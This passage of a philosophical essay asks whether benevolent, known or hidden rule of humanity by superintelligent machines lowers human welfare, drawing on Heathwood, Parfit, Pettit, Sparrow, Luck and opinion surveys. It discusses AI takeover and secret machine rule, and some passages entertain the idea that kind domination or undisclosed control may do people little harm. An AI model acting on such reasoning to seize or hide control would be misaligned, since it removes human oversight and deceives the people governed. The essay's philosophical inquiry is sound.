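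The last row shows where this account is stricter than hedonism, which counts only how Ines's work feels to her. She wants her work to be useful, and if the machines keep a bus route running only to give her something to do, they frustrate that want even if she loves the job. With this frustration included, the cure no longer makes up for what she loses, and she ends up 2 points worse off than when she was free and ill.

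How much Ines loses also depends on how much of a say she had to begin with. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people for Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78.4% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. If Ines's want for a say is already mostly frustrated, with f at −0.5, the machines take only 2 more points from her. But she might instead want ordinary people together to have a say. A working democracy largely fulfils that want, however little her own vote counts, so she would lose nearly the full 8 points.

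### Actual wants and informed wants

Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Philosophers who count only informed wants would disregard the craving if he would lose it on learning of the allergy. Heathwood prefers to count actual wants. On his view, getting the pie is good in itself, but eating it is still a mistake because it frustrates many later wants, such as the want not to feel sick.

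The choice could matter a lot under machine rule, because many people may want a say mainly as a means to something else. Heathwood gives the example of someone who hopes for snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Similarly, if Ines wants a vote only to get decent hospitals, and the machines run better hospitals than any elected government did, then losing the vote doesn't make her worse off. If she knew this about the hospitals, she might even stop wanting the vote.

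She might also want a say for its own sake, in which case no fact about hospitals would change her mind. Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that people value taking part in democratic government because it affirms their status as free and equal members of a community, and not only because it leads to better decisions. He rejects the preference account because wants can rest on prejudice or false information. But if he is right about what people value, many of them would still want a say if they were fully informed.

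Counting informed wants also carries a danger. A machine ruler could argue that its rule benefits even people who hate it, because they would welcome it if they understood it properly. James Griffin's objection to informed wants, which Heathwood quotes, answers this well. Griffin might love caviar if he trained his palate, but giving it to him now would do him no favour. Likewise, people who detest being ruled get little from an arrangement they would have enjoyed if better informed.

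### Momentary wants and wants about a whole life

Parfit thinks that adding up every want gives absurd results. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Every morning the addict wakes with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available. The addict regrets the addiction only mildly, so the daily fulfilments outweigh the regret and W goes up. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug has made this person's life better. He proposes counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the drug has not made their life better.

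Control probably matters more on this version. Ines may think about politics for ten minutes a week, and her desire for a say is easily outnumbered by her desires for lunch, sleep and a seat on the train. But if she had to choose between a whole life as a free citizen and one as a well-kept pet, she might readily choose freedom, even knowing that the pet would get more of what it wanted from day to day. She might also choose to be the pet, since plenty of people mostly hope for a quiet life.

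The whole-life version has problems too. Some people never form a view about their life as a whole, and this version oddly implies that nothing could be good or bad for them. Heathwood also cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who question whether a want about one's whole life should always override more immediate wants that conflict with it.

### Wants shown in choice and wants that are felt

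Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so whatever they freely choose is what they most wanted. In the other sense, they want what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who needs company, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. In the behavioural sense, he most wanted to make the visit, but only the walk appealed to him. Heathwood argues that only wants in the second sense matter for welfare.

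Many people vote out of a sense of duty, roughly as Gosling visits his acquaintance. If duty is the only reason they want a say, then on Heathwood's view losing it does them no direct harm, and some may be relieved. Others care intensely about politics. Heathwood lists having your candidate win an election among the typical objects of genuine attraction, and he counts wants based on ideals as long as the person truly cares about the ideal rather than grudgingly subscribing to it.

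Another of his examples, from Fred Feldman, helps with the case of people who have never considered machine rule. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to fulfil this want than almost any other she has that day, and it is completely fulfilled, but her day is no better. Heathwood concludes that a want with no feeling behind it adds nothing to welfare. If a dinosaur did start to eat Lois, she would intensely want it to stop.

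Most people today probably want not to be ruled by machines in much the same way Lois does. They would choose human rule if asked, but they get no joy from having it. If so, fulfilling that want adds little to welfare in a free society, and most of the loss under machine rule comes from frustrating a much stronger want that people would develop once they knew they were ruled.

### Harsh, known and hidden rule

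Harsh rule by machines is bad for people on every version of the preference account. People who are frightened and hurt want the treatment to stop, both at the time and when they think about their lives as a whole. They would still want this if they had more information, and they clearly feel the desire.

When machines rule kindly and people know they are being ruled, the effect on welfare is much harder to judge. Ines loses 8 or gains 10, depending on her health beforehand, and the loss disappears if she wanted a say only as a means to good hospitals. If she cares more about her freedom after losing it than she did before, the loss grows.

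Kind rule that is hidden frustrates the same want for a say, and usually also the want not to be deceived about who governs. Suppose Ines has this second want too, with strength 3. A free and healthy life now scores 32. Known rule scores 24 because it frustrates only her want for a say, while hidden rule frustrates both wants and scores 18. Hiding the truth therefore makes her worse off. For a hedonist, hiding it does no harm in itself and may spare her some dread.

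But knowledge can also strengthen a want. If learning the truth raised the strength of Ines's want for a say from 4 to 10, known rule would score 18, the same as hidden rule. If it rose above 10, known rule would be worse. On Heathwood's version, hidden rule may do even less harm than these figures suggest, since a want that people rarely feel has little weight. And some philosophers who accept the preference account deny that a frustration nobody notices can harm anyone.

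### Does wanting humanity to govern itself count?

So far Ines's wants have been about her own life. But some people want humans to go on governing themselves for thousands of years, and it is unclear whether the fulfillment of that want affects their own welfare.

Parfit illustrates the problem with a case in which you meet a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease, and you strongly want him to be cured. You never see him again, and he later recovers without your knowledge. If fulfilling any want makes a person's life go better, his recovery improves your life, which Parfit finds implausible. The same view also implies that a woman who died in 1950 hoping that humans would always be free would be worse off because of a machine takeover in 2100.

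Parfit's alternative, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only wants about one's own life. He illustrates it with an exile who can never hear from his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for the exile on this theory. Describing his want as a want to be *someone whose children do well* doesn't change this, because it is really still a want about the children. But if he worked hard to bring them up properly and their lives go badly because of his mistakes, his own life has gone worse, even if he never learns of it, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't.

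Applied to machine rule, this divides preferences fairly sensibly. A general hope that humanity will govern itself resembles the exile's hope for his children, and doesn't count. Wanting a vote counts, as does wanting nobody to be able to order you about. So does the desire of a campaigner who spends thirty years trying to keep AI under human control and fails, because her life's main project has failed. Wanting to live under a human government is a borderline case. It could be the same general hope in different words, but who governs you affects what others can do to you, so it seems to be at least partly about your own life.

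Mark Overvold proposes a sharper test, on which a want counts only if the person must exist for it to be fulfilled. Your want to have a say passes, but your want that humans govern themselves fails, because they could do so without you. Heathwood objects that the test excludes too much. Some fans care as much about their team winning as about anything in their own lives, and a win seems good for them, though the team could have won without them. Someone might care about human self-government in the same way.

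Heathwood has suggested instead restricting the account to outcomes the person is aware of. This lets the fan benefit from a win he hears about, and explains why you don't benefit from the stranger's cure if you never hear of it. Machine rule would then harm everyone who knew of it and cared about human freedom, but would harm nobody in this way if it stayed hidden. The usual objection is that a secret affair seems to harm the deceived spouse. Mark Lukas needs no restriction because he accepts that the stranger's cure makes your life go better.

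This dispute matters less for known machine rule, because most of what people would personally lose, such as a vote that counts or the power to refuse an order, concerns their own lives and so passes both Parfit's test and Overvold's. It matters most for hidden rule and for people with grand hopes for the species, whose loss could be very large or nothing at all, depending on how the dispute is settled.

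### What people say they want

Surveys of what people would choose bear directly on welfare under the preference account, but not under hedonism, which counts only how people would feel. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) comes closest to asking directly about life under machine rule. It asked, "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?", and had people choose among the twelve futures from *Life 3.0*, including "Benevolent Dictator" and "Protector God". But its 14,866 respondents volunteered for a survey that accompanied the book, so their answers can't stand in for the general public's.

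Better samples exist for narrower questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults from that autumn. Respondents read a description of AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, then rated reasons for and against developing it. The replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it according to 65%, and 66% thought the same of possible human extinction. The first figure was 75% among people who knew most about what AI can already do and 49% among those who knew least. But 66% also thought that creating abundance and eliminating scarcity was a good reason to go ahead. Many people therefore want both the abundance that kind machines would provide and the human decision-making that those machines would replace.

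In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 60% of US adults said AI should have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and another 27% accepted some role, nearly all of them a small one. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, although 72% had used a major AI tool.

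Younger voters seem more willing to hand over power. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. According to The Washington Times (2025), they were asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. 41% were in favour and 49% were against, including 35% who were strongly against. Over a third would also let an AI determine people's rights, or control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) had already reported that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions.

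These answers are decent evidence that many people want something that machine rule would deny them, and that a sizeable minority may not. They are much weaker evidence of how strong the want is, since 60% opposition could come from people who would fight to keep human government or from people who mildly prefer it. And, like Lois in the museum, respondents may be reporting a want they have never felt.

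The polls also don't show whether people want human control for its own sake. The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll of young voters and is alarmed by the results, thinks many of these voters see existing institutions as so broken that AI could hardly do worse. If so, their support depends on the results they expect, and other people's opposition might too. Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to separating a wish for human control from a wish for good results by asking Americans who should read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than humans. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human. The 81% may want human involvement for its own sake, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes their answer to a lack of trust in AI, which a long record of good results might overcome.

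People's behaviour doesn't settle what they want either. In Pew Research Center's survey, 66% wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, yet some Claude users ask it what to do about their relationships and follow the answer. An economist might conclude that people want AI's guidance after all. But on Heathwood's account, a choice is no better a guide to what people want than a poll answer, because people often choose things they aren't attracted to.

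None of these national polls included a question about control that people could never take back, and this is the biggest gap. A 25-year-old who would let an AI write the laws may well assume that voters could remove it if it did badly, as they can remove a government. Her answer shows that she is willing to delegate, but she could still strongly want to keep the power to stop delegating.

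## Whether being under another's power is itself a loss

Suppose the young voter who would let an AI write the laws doesn't mind if nobody can ever take that power back. She likes the laws, her life is pleasant, and she gives the arrangement no further thought. A hedonist can find nothing wrong with her situation, and on the preference account she has lost little or nothing. In Sparrow's view, she has become a pet, however well she is treated.

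### Why a kind machine would still dominate people

On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Sparrow applies this test to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Such a machine could interfere in almost any human choice, since writers on the subject generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. The remaining question is whether it could interfere arbitrarily.

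Interference is not arbitrary if people can force the stronger party to respect their interests as they themselves see them. A democratic government can tax people without dominating them, because they can challenge the tax in public and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Nobody could overthrow the machine, so even if it left people alone, they would do as they like only for as long as it let them. Pettit compares people in this position to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack. The horse goes wherever it likes but isn't free, because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that freedom in this sense is both more and less than going through life unimpeded. It rules out a power to interfere arbitrarily, even an unused one, but it allows interference that isn't arbitrary, such as the tax.

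Sparrow argues that a dictator who does only what is good for people is still a dictator, because they could not resist if he did something else. He therefore rejects the objection that a friendly machine would interfere only when it was good for us. A more promising objection is that the machine could ask people what they want and then do it, much as civil servants carry out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow thinks this objection has some merit, but he holds that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that people must be able to stop whoever holds it if the reasons given don't convince them. A machine that consulted people only out of courtesy would not meet this condition, because they could not stop it.

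Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the machine were *unable* to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and he wonders whether a machine with hardwired desires would count as an agent. The limit would also be risky, because the machine's fixed idea of human interests might be slightly wrong.

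Pettit has a quick test for domination, the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference because they know that nobody has arbitrary power over them. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have good reason to flatter it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them. They might live in fear that their good fortune would end, and they would find it hard to plan while worrying about how the machine would react.

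These are losses of welfare, but the other accounts already cover them. Hedonists count fear because it is unpleasant, and desire theories count spoiled plans because they are frustrated wants. The test can also fail. After a century of kind treatment, people might look into the machine's cameras without unease, even though it had as much power over them as ever. Without the fear and flattery, Sparrow's case rests only on the fact that the machine could interfere.

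Human institutions hold some unaccountable power too, so domination is a matter of degree. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the European Commission, an unelected body with substantial power over EU member states. National governments, the European Parliament and the courts can check it, though critics argue that some domination remains. These checks work because the people who apply them can understand what the Commission is doing. Rost argues that such checks would fail with a superintelligence, even one with a narrow legal mandate and an official shutdown procedure, because people can't contest a decision unless they can tell whether it is arbitrary. If so, a right of appeal against the machines would do little to make people freer.

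### Should we want a good God to exist?

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that if Sparrow is right, people who hope that God exists should think of this as hoping for a master, though few do.

As Luck sets it out, Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the machine with a God who has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness, and who may never have intervened in the world. Everything Sparrow holds against the machine also applies to this God. God's goodness doesn't give people any control over God. They could not overthrow God, and they could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Luck also doubts that hardwired kindness would stop a machine from being an agent, since you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are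 still an agent.

So anyone who would like a good God to exist has to reject some part of the argument. Luck rejects the idea that we should want to be completely free, and he supports this by comparing two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop wonderful technology, and people slowly become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better. He concludes that we should want *optimal* rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much as we can have while a well-motivated power remains able to stop us when that is right.

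Parents already have power of roughly this kind. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible. She argues that a system that made all misuse of parental power impossible would also deprive children of intimacy and good care. Luck uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

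The comparison with God is clever but proves less than it seems to. Some people accept the conclusion. Christopher Hitchens, for one, objected to God as a sort of celestial dictator. People who want God to exist may think that eternal life, or justice for the dead, makes up for having a master, but domination would then still be a loss. God is also good by definition, at least in the version Luck uses, whereas people would have to find out whether a machine was good. Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge its record. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of master.

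In the alien case, the machine's power benefits the aliens. Luck concedes that the better future is not better for humanity, judged by its interests at the time, so the example can't show that domination does people no harm. Protecting the aliens may not even require domination. Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes on the drinker's own orders and so doesn't dominate him. People could likewise ask a machine, while they were still decent, to stop them from committing atrocities. But if they could cancel the request, they could do so after becoming corrupt and attack when the notice ran out. Luck is therefore right that complete protection would require a power that people could not take back.

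Parental power is a poor model for permanent rule because children grow up, and a court can remove a child from parents who abuse that power. Parental power would seem much less benign if it lasted for life and nobody could hold the parents accountable.

### Loss of welfare or loss of standing?

Sparrow and Luck disagree about what we should want, but neither settles whether domination makes a person's life go worse *for her*. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) notes that a life can be beautiful or morally admirable without being good for the person who lives it. In the same way, domination might wrong people, or give them a humiliatingly low standing, without reducing their welfare. In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Schmidt (2015) classes Pettit's freedom as a social and legal status, which is different from having a wide range of options. For example,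 someone who never votes can rightly complain if the state removes her from the electoral register, but her life may go as well as before.

Imagine an island whose machine ruler is kind and has never overruled anyone. A storm cuts the only cable through which the machine can act, and a crew repairs it two days later. Nobody on the island notices, and the machine would not have intervened during the outage anyway. By Pettit's definition, the islanders were free of the machine while the cable was down and unfree again once it was repaired, but it is hard to believe that they were better off during the outage.

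Someone might reply that things that never happen do affect how well our lives go. A friend who would drop you if you fell ill is a poor friend, even if you stay healthy all your life, and Pettit emphasizes such cases in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). If friendship is part of welfare, having a friend like that makes your life worse. But friendship depends on what the friend *would* do, and a good friend is no worse a friend because they could betray you. A machine that would stay kind whatever happened does fairly well by that standard.

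Being subject to unused power therefore seems to be at most a small loss of welfare. It could still be a serious wrong, and the loss formula would then leave out a reason to prevent machine rule.

### Autonomy as part of a good life

Machines that make people's decisions for them also reduce autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own values and choices. A person can have autonomy without freedom from domination, or the reverse. A woman who lets an astrologer make all her decisions has little autonomy, but he doesn't dominate her, because she can fire him. The islanders have plenty of autonomy, although their ruler dominates them.

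John Stuart Mill called a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". He wrote that human nature is like a tree, which has to grow according to its own inner forces, and not like a machine built to a model. He allowed that a person might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way without choosing for himself, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. That question seems to be more about the person's merit than his welfare, so the chapter gives less clear support than its title suggests to the view that being under another's power is itself a loss of welfare.

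In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin writes that he would not let anyone else take charge of his life, even if he constantly made a mess of it and they would do better. He thinks that deciding for oneself is part of what makes a life human, and that people value this over and above happiness.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Kind machines could easily provide the options, but they would take away some independence whenever they coerced or manipulated anyone. But Raz argues that people need autonomy to do well in societies like ours, which are organised around individual choice, so people elsewhere could possibly do well without it. If machines chose everybody's spouse and career,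 as families once did in much of the world, people born into that system might lose much less than those who remembered choosing.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) cites Mill, Rawls, Nussbaum and others for the claim that imposing subordinate traits on highly capable, rational agents would significantly reduce their well-being. The claim is about AI systems, but the reasoning should apply to people at least as well.

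A simple sum shows how much depends on which of these things count as welfare:

**O = E + a × A − d × D**

Here E is the value of everything else in a person's life, such as health and friendship. A is the share of important choices she makes herself, and D is the degree to which someone else dominates her, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a and d set how much autonomy and domination matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free life has E = 5, A = 0.8 and D = 0.1, since nobody escapes other people's power entirely. Kind machines raise E to 6 and D to 1. If they are hands-off, A stays at 0.8, and if they are intrusive, it falls to 0.2.

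| Situation | Neither counts (a = 0, d = 0) | Autonomy counts (a = 2, d = 0) | Both count (a = 2, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free life | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Kind, hands-off machines | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Kind, intrusive machines | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

If neither autonomy nor freedom from domination counts toward welfare, people gain from both hands-off and intrusive machine rule. If only autonomy counts, they gain from hands-off rule and lose slightly from intrusive rule. They lose under both only if domination itself reduces welfare, which the island case makes doubtful. The objective account therefore gives much stronger grounds for fearing machines that run people's lives than for fearing machines that could do so but don't.

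### Autonomy as only a means

Some philosophers deny that autonomy is good in itself. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists several critics of its value, including Mikhail Valdman, who argues in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010) that managing one's own affairs has no value in itself. On his view, you would lose nothing by letting experts run your life if they could reliably do it by your own values and better than you could. "Orthonomy" comes from the Greek for "correct" and means following the right rule instead of one's own. A sufficiently wise machine could presumably help people do that.

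Cochrane thinks that if liberty is valuable only as a means, we can't explain what is wrong with Truman Burbank's life in the film *The Truman Show*. Truman is happy, but without his knowledge his life is a television programme, and his wife and friends are actors. Cochrane says most of us think this life is bad for him because he cannot form and pursue his own plans. But Truman also has no real marriage or friends, and he is wrong about nearly everything that matters to him. Any of these could explain why we pity him, so the example doesn't show that a lack of autonomy is bad in itself.

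Griffin's refusal is better evidence, because nobody deceives him and he grants that the other person would do better. A sceptic can still attribute it to habit. In ordinary life, people who take charge of others often misjudge what those others want and stop listening to them, so we learn to resist, and we may keep resisting even when asked to imagine a perfect manager. This explanation is plausible for some people, but others would think it through calmly and still want to make their own mistakes. For them the dispute matters less, since the preference account already counts frustrating that want as a loss.

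### What contented animals suggest

People already rule creatures less capable than themselves, and many of those creatures seem content. Cochrane argues that for most animals freedom is only a means to other goods, such as avoiding suffering. He compares breeding and training a horse for show-jumping with breeding and training a child to be a gymnast. This harms the child even if everyone treats her well, because people can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. A horse can't, so if it has a good stable and a gentle trainer, Cochrane sees no harm in the lack of freedom itself. He leaves open whether great apes, whales and dolphins are more like the child, and suggests giving them the benefit of the doubt.

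By this test, subjugation harms people however clever their rulers are. The test is whether people can reflect on their goals, which doesn't depend on how they compare with anyone else. They would still be capable of this even if a superintelligence thought human reflection hardly better than a dog's.

If machines made every decision for so long that people lost the ability to reflect on their goals, then by this test people, like the horse, would no longer have an interest in liberty for its own sake. Awkwardly for the test, subjugation thorough enough to destroy that ability would then no longer be a harm in itself. Cochrane could reply that losing the ability is a harm, which seems right for those who once had it. It is less clear what their great-grandchildren, who never had it, would have lost.

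Schmidt takes no position on whether freedom is good in itself for animals. Cochrane thinks that if freedom is only a means to other goods, owners could provide those goods directly and forget about freedom. Schmidt argues that they can't, because an animal's wants change over time and owners often don't know what it wants. Animals also need some control over their surroundings. In a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steve Maier, dogs that could stop a series of electric shocks recovered quickly, while dogs that received the same shocks but could not stop them later showed signs of helplessness. Schmidt's model of a good arrangement is the life of Tommy, a dog he knew as a student in Santiago de Chile. A family fed Tommy but didn't keep him in, and he spent his days barking at cars, visiting neighbours and sometimes walking Schmidt home.

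Part of this reasoning weakens when the rulers are far more capable than the ruled. Schmidt notes that people tend to underestimate how much they will change. A machine might predict what a woman will want in ten years better than she could, and would then have less need to leave her options open in case it was wrong. People would still need control, although small choices might satisfy much of that need, as they seem to have done in the Connecticut nursing home.

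Schmidt also points out that a restriction can be worse for a creature that doesn't understand it. People put up with an unpleasant operation because they know what it is for, but a dog at the vet doesn't know. People ruled by a superintelligence would often be in the same position, unable to understand its reasons even if it tried to explain them.

*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* asks less of animals than Cochrane does, arguing that any creature capable of agency has an interest in liberty. Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, want to free animals from human domination without separating them from humans, which might also be a model for people living alongside superior machines. Schmidt, however, questions whether animals should care about power that nobody ever uses. People, unlike dogs, can understand that someone holds such power over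 them, and they can mind it. But then the harm comes from their frustrated desire to be free of that power or from the unpleasant thought of it, so unused power still has no clear harm of its own.

### Is lost autonomy beyond compensation?

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) calls the loss of autonomy an existential risk, a term usually reserved for extinction and comparable disasters. He assumes that the machines act in people's best interests. In his scenario, as the machines become wiser, people have less and less reason to decide anything for themselves. Eventually all of humanity lives under something like a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage an adult's affairs. Krook imagines a car that refuses to drive you to your best friend's birthday party because rain has made the roads dangerous. He also expects people to lose skills they stop using, and cites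 a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

His main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. She told a judge that she just wanted her life back. Her case shows how much a person can hate losing control, and she was harmed according to both hedonism and the preference account. But her case doesn't show that the loss would be bad for someone who didn't hate it.

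Krook assumes that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, which is too strong. People often trade autonomy for other goods, for example when they join an army or move into a care home. And if losing autonomy outweighed everything else, it would hardly matter whether the machines tortured people or looked after them, yet almost anyone would choose to be looked after. The word "existential" doesn't settle how bad the loss would be for people either. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* applies the word to dispositions that would increase machines' potential to control us, whether or not the machines would try to reduce our well-being.

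### No longer the main characters

People could lose something even if the machines never gave them an order. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the rich and mostly happy society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Superintelligent Minds run its ships and cities, and people live for about four hundred years in perfect health. Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's main problem is that people need to be needed, and the Minds don't need them. He sees the same problem in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, where four children help to defeat the White Witch but the lion Aslan could have managed without them. He doubts that it would help to give people little jobs that any Mind could do better and almost instantly. He asks whether you wouldn't prefer the same health, wealth and opportunities without Minds taking over the role of main character.

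*The AI takeover* (2025), an essay on what people would lose under a caring machine ruler, adds that their emotions and virtues might become shallower. Courage would be play-acting in a perfectly safe world, and generosity would require no sacrifice in a world of plenty. This is probably an exaggeration. However safe the world became, people would still fall in love with people who didn't love them back, and telling them would take some courage.

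Living alongside cleverer machines is a loss on any objective account of welfare that includes achievement. It is also a loss for anyone who wants humans to make the discoveries, if that want counts towards welfare. But most of this loss doesn't come from subjugation. As *The AI takeover* points out, any sufficiently advanced AI would displace people from the forefront of science, whether or not it ruled them. An obedient superintelligence that cured every disease on request would leave medical researchers with as little to do as a ruling one. The loss therefore counts towards L only if the baseline is a world without such machines. Subjugation would also take away people's power to decide how far the displacement should go, for instance by keeping machines out of some branch of mathematics so that humans could work it out themselves.

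Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended the Minds. One argued that people need the Minds to protect them from human conquerors. Another suggested that superintelligences could run simulated worlds where each person believed she was saving the day with her best friends, and the friends' admiration was real. She would feel needed as long as she never found out that superintelligences were running the simulation.

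## Whether control that people never discover can harm them

The woman who saves the day in a simulated world is wrong about both the danger and the place she saved, since neither was real. People under hidden, kind rule would be wrong about far less. Their cities, jobs and marriages would all be real, and their one great mistake would be to think that humans were in charge. Philosophers have long argued about whether something you never find out about can make your life worse, but their examples mostly involve fake worlds or false friends, so it is unclear how far their arguments apply to hidden rulers.

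### Hidden rulers, fake worlds and false friends

People can be wrong about who controls them, whether the world around them is real, or whether the people they trust care for them. The famous examples combine these mistakes in different ways. In one, a businessman's family only pretends to love him. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep most of humanity in pods and feed them a shared simulation of the late twentieth century.

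| Example | Real surroundings? | Genuine relationships? | Free of secret control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden kind rule by machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| The deceived businessman | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Nozick's experience machine | No | No | She picks the programme, then forgets |
| *The Matrix* | No | Yes | No |
| *The Truman Show* | No | No | No |

If we pity the businessman because his wife doesn't love him, that gives us no reason to pity a devoted couple under hidden machine rule. Nor does the complaint that nothing in the experience machine really happens, since the couple's house and baby are real. An objection to hidden rule has to concern the control itself, or what the machines must do to keep it secret.

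Pryor argues in *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, an essay in Christopher Grau's collection *Philosophers Explore The Matrix* (2005), that people can be wrong about something nobody could ever discover. His students often say the simulated world is "true for" the people inside it, and he replies that Mount Everest was 8,850 metres tall before anyone existed to measure it. If the machines destroyed every trace of their war with humanity and then announced that it had never happened, they would be lying. By the same reasoning, machines that rule in secret still rule, even if nobody can ever find out.

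People who think that humans govern them when machines do are mistaken, but it is less clear that people in a simulated world have false beliefs. In the same collection, David Chalmers argues that people in the Matrix have mostly true beliefs. On his view, their tables and buildings exist but are ultimately made of computation, and many religious people already think that someone outside space and time made the world. In a review of the book, *Philosophers Explore The Matrix*, Hazlett (2006) objects that it matters whether somebody meant to deceive them. A traveller's drawing of an animal he made up is a deception even if you have never seen any other animal.

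### The case for unfelt harm

In his essay "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Nagel thinks the man has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. In his view, discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad for us.

The same could go for machine rule. Most people would be appalled to learn that machines had secretly governed them for fifty years, and their horror would be about all fifty years, not just the moment of discovery. That horror is some evidence of harm, but people can also be appalled by something that did them no harm. A man who learns that last week's delicious stew was horse may feel ill, though the stew did him only good. We still have to ask what the harm of secret machine rule would be.

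*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) quotes Fred Feldman's version of Shelly Kagan's case of the deceived businessman. The businessman is happy because he thinks he has a good career, the respect of his community and a loving family. In fact his colleagues despise him, his wife is unfaithful and his children hate him. He seems worse off than a man whose life feels the same but whose family loves him. But in "Me and My Life" (1994), Kagan suggested that the businessman's *life* may be going badly even though *he* is not badly off, because how well off a person is should depend on facts about his own body and mind.

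Pryor has tried a similar case on his students. He offers them $10 to let their friends ridicule them in secret, and promises to hypnotise them so that they forget the deal at once. At least 95% refuse. This is good evidence that people care about more than their own experiences, but $10 is too small a sum to show much about how *much* they care. The philosopher Dan Weijers finds that non-philosophers confidently answer the general question of whether an event they never experience could make their lives worse, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

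The most famous argument of this kind comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagines a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you think it is all really happening. If only experience matters, you should plug in for life. Nozick thinks we would refuse, and he gives three reasons:

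- We want to *do* certain things, and not merely to have the experience of doing them.
- We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor witty.
- The machine limits us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

These reasons count for little against hidden machine rule. A nurse whose government is secretly a machine still treats patients, has a character and lives in a world that nobody programmed. Nozick's greatest worry about experience machines, "their living of our lives for us", is more relevant. Suppose that hidden rulers quietly steer customers towards a woman's bakery to make her happy. Her bread is real, but her success is partly their doing. The more the rulers arrange how people's projects turn out, the closer those people come to living in an experience machine.

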